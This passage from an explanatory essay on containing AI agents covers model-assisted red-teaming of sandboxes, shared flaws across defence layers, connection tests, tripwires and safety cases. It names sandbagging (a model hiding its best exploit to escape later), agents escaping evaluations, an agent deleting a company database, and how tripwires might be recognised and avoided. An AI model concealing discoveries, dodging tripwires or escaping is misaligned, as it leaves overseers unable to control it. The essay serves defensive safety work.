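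### Finding the flaws first

Developers can also use models to find flaws in a boundary before an agent exploits them. This would help most if a defender's model and a model trying to escape tended to find the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five attempts per group. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different crash.

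Fixing those two bugs would have stopped most of the successful attacks, but when Anthropic removed them from the test, Mythos Preview succeeded using others. A defender therefore has to keep looking for bugs after fixing the first ones. The models may also agree less on which bugs to exploit when nobody gives them a list of crashes to start from.

A developer's newest model may be the best attacker the developer has, so testing the container with an older model could miss flaws that the new one would find. The developer can ask the new model to attack its own container, but the model might hide its best discovery so that it could escape later. Comparing its results with those of outside experts and other developers' models would make concealment harder, though it can't rule it out.

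Defenders have some advantages. They can read the source code and fix the flaws they find, and they can start before the agent does. An agent in a sandbox has limited time, and its failed attempts may alert the defenders. These advantages shrink when a company takes weeks to install a patch or depends on a supplier to write one.

### When layers share a flaw

Several layers can be much safer than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer runs a dangerous test inside a container, a virtual machine and a network filter, and an agent gets through each layer in one test in 100. If the failures are independent, it gets through all three in one test in a million.

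Now suppose that the same administrator password works on all the layers, and that an agent finds it in one test in 1,000. The chance that all *n* layers fail is then

P(all fail) = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

where *s* is the chance of the shared failure and *q* is the chance that a layer fails for some other reason. With *s* at 0.001 and *q* at about 0.009, each layer on its own still fails in one test in 100.

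| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared password |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The developer who multiplied the three rates underestimated the risk by a factor of about 1,000, even though every layer performed as expected in its own tests. A fourth layer with the same password would add almost no protection. Using a different password for each layer removes the shared failure and lowers the risk to about one in a million, and it probably costs much less than adding a layer.

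Shared flaws can be less obvious than this. Most of Claude Cowork's isolation mechanisms, for example, depended on one guest kernel. Nested containers usually depend on the same host kernel. The same team may have configured every layer with the same mistaken belief about what a service can do. And if the monitor is a copy of the agent's model, reasoning that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor.

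Getting through one layer can also make the next one easier to attack, even if the two have no bug in common. An agent that controls a virtual machine may find credentials there, or learn how the network filter works. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues would put intrusion detection in the outer layers, which the agent can attack only after breaking an inner one. An alarm there gives staff a chance to shut the agent down before it gets further.

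### Checking a boundary

The easiest check is to test the connections before every run. A small program starts in the agent's place, with the same credentials, and tries to reach several outside addresses through direct connections, domain lookups and every service the agent can use. If anything gets through, the run doesn't start. A test like this would probably have caught the open internet connections in Anthropic's evaluations, where everyone had relied on a mistaken description.

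A simple test might not have caught the flaw in OpenAI's package server, because it checks only the routes its author has thought of. Settings can also change during a long run, so the test has to be repeated. Its result should come from software that the agent can't alter.

A tripwire catches some of what the test misses. Staff might plant a fake cloud key, or a server that no task needs, and have software raise an alarm if anything touches it. If nine of the ten keys on a disk are fakes and the agent can't tell which, its first attempt to use a key has a 90% chance of setting off the alarm. An agent that recognises the fakes can avoid them, so Babcock and colleagues say an AGI shouldn't be able to inspect its tripwires in detail or remove them. The alarm should stop the run without waiting for a person, since OpenAI's staff received a real warning in June and let the test continue.

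The developer can use other models to attack the boundary and search for routes through it that nobody has listed. The attacking model should refuse as little as possible and have a high token limit, and the developer should repeat the attack whenever the boundary changes or a stronger model appears. The attack needs to run inside a second boundary, like the virtual machine that Marchand and colleagues put around their containers.

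If 300 such attacks all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that a similar attack would succeed less than about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence about a more capable attacker, and may be weak evidence even about the same attacker with more time. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose with the number of tokens, and they warn that a lack of successes at one token limit doesn't rule out a vulnerability.

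The results can go into a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. OpenAI proposed this in September 2026, and operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. Part of one for a test of a dangerous model might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
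| The agent can't reach the internet | Connection tests before and during the run | A new service or a changed setting |
| The agent can't take over the host | Failed attacks by the strongest available models | A stronger model or a newly published flaw |
| An attempt to escape stops the run | Staff set off the tripwires on purpose | An agent that recognises the tripwires |
| An escaped agent finds nothing valuable | A list of every credential and machine on the network | A credential that someone adds later |

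The last column is the most useful because staff can use it to check whether the argument still holds. A safety case for OpenAI's July test would have needed a claim that agents couldn't use the package server to reach the internet, and someone would have had to find evidence for it. Writing the case doesn't guarantee that anyone looks hard enough, especially if the people writing it want the test to go ahead. Reviewers who don't depend on the project's success should therefore be able to reject the case.

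### Whether to build something that needs a box

Some people conclude that nobody should build a system that is safe only while it stays in a box. If one escape could do irreversible harm, the box has to work the first time, and testing cannot establish that it will. Developers also build powerful systems to use them, so they will be under pressure to open the box a little further each year. Even a perfect box around one company's system doesn't protect anyone from a rival's system that has no box. Yudkowsky treats boxes as one of the shortcuts people propose to avoid the harder problem of building an AI that is safe to begin with.

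Babcock and colleagues suggest that the first system with human-level abilities may surprise its builders, who may have meant to build something narrower. If the system is already in a container, they have a chance to notice its abilities before it can act on anything outside. A container can be useful even if it would eventually fail. For example, withstanding an escape attempt for two days is enough if staff discover the attempt on the first day.

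Most failures don't involve a brilliant adversary. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, an ordinary restriction on its token would have stopped it. Such restrictions are worth having today even though a much more capable model might get past them.

The two positions conflict mainly over systems whose escape would be irreversible. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and repair its servers, so a small chance of another such escape may be worth accepting. If escape meant a permanent loss of control, the one-in-1,000 risk from the shared password would be far too high. A developer that ran 500 independent tests at that risk would have about a 39% chance of at least one escape. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly sets aside existential risk, so its case for strong boundaries doesn't rebut this argument.

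The case for containing current agents is much stronger than the case for doing without containment. But if a system could cause irreversible harm and no independent reviewer can show that it is contained, the case against building it is stronger than the case for building it. Developers don't know exactly when a new model will become such a system, but they can at least decide before training it which test results would make them stop.
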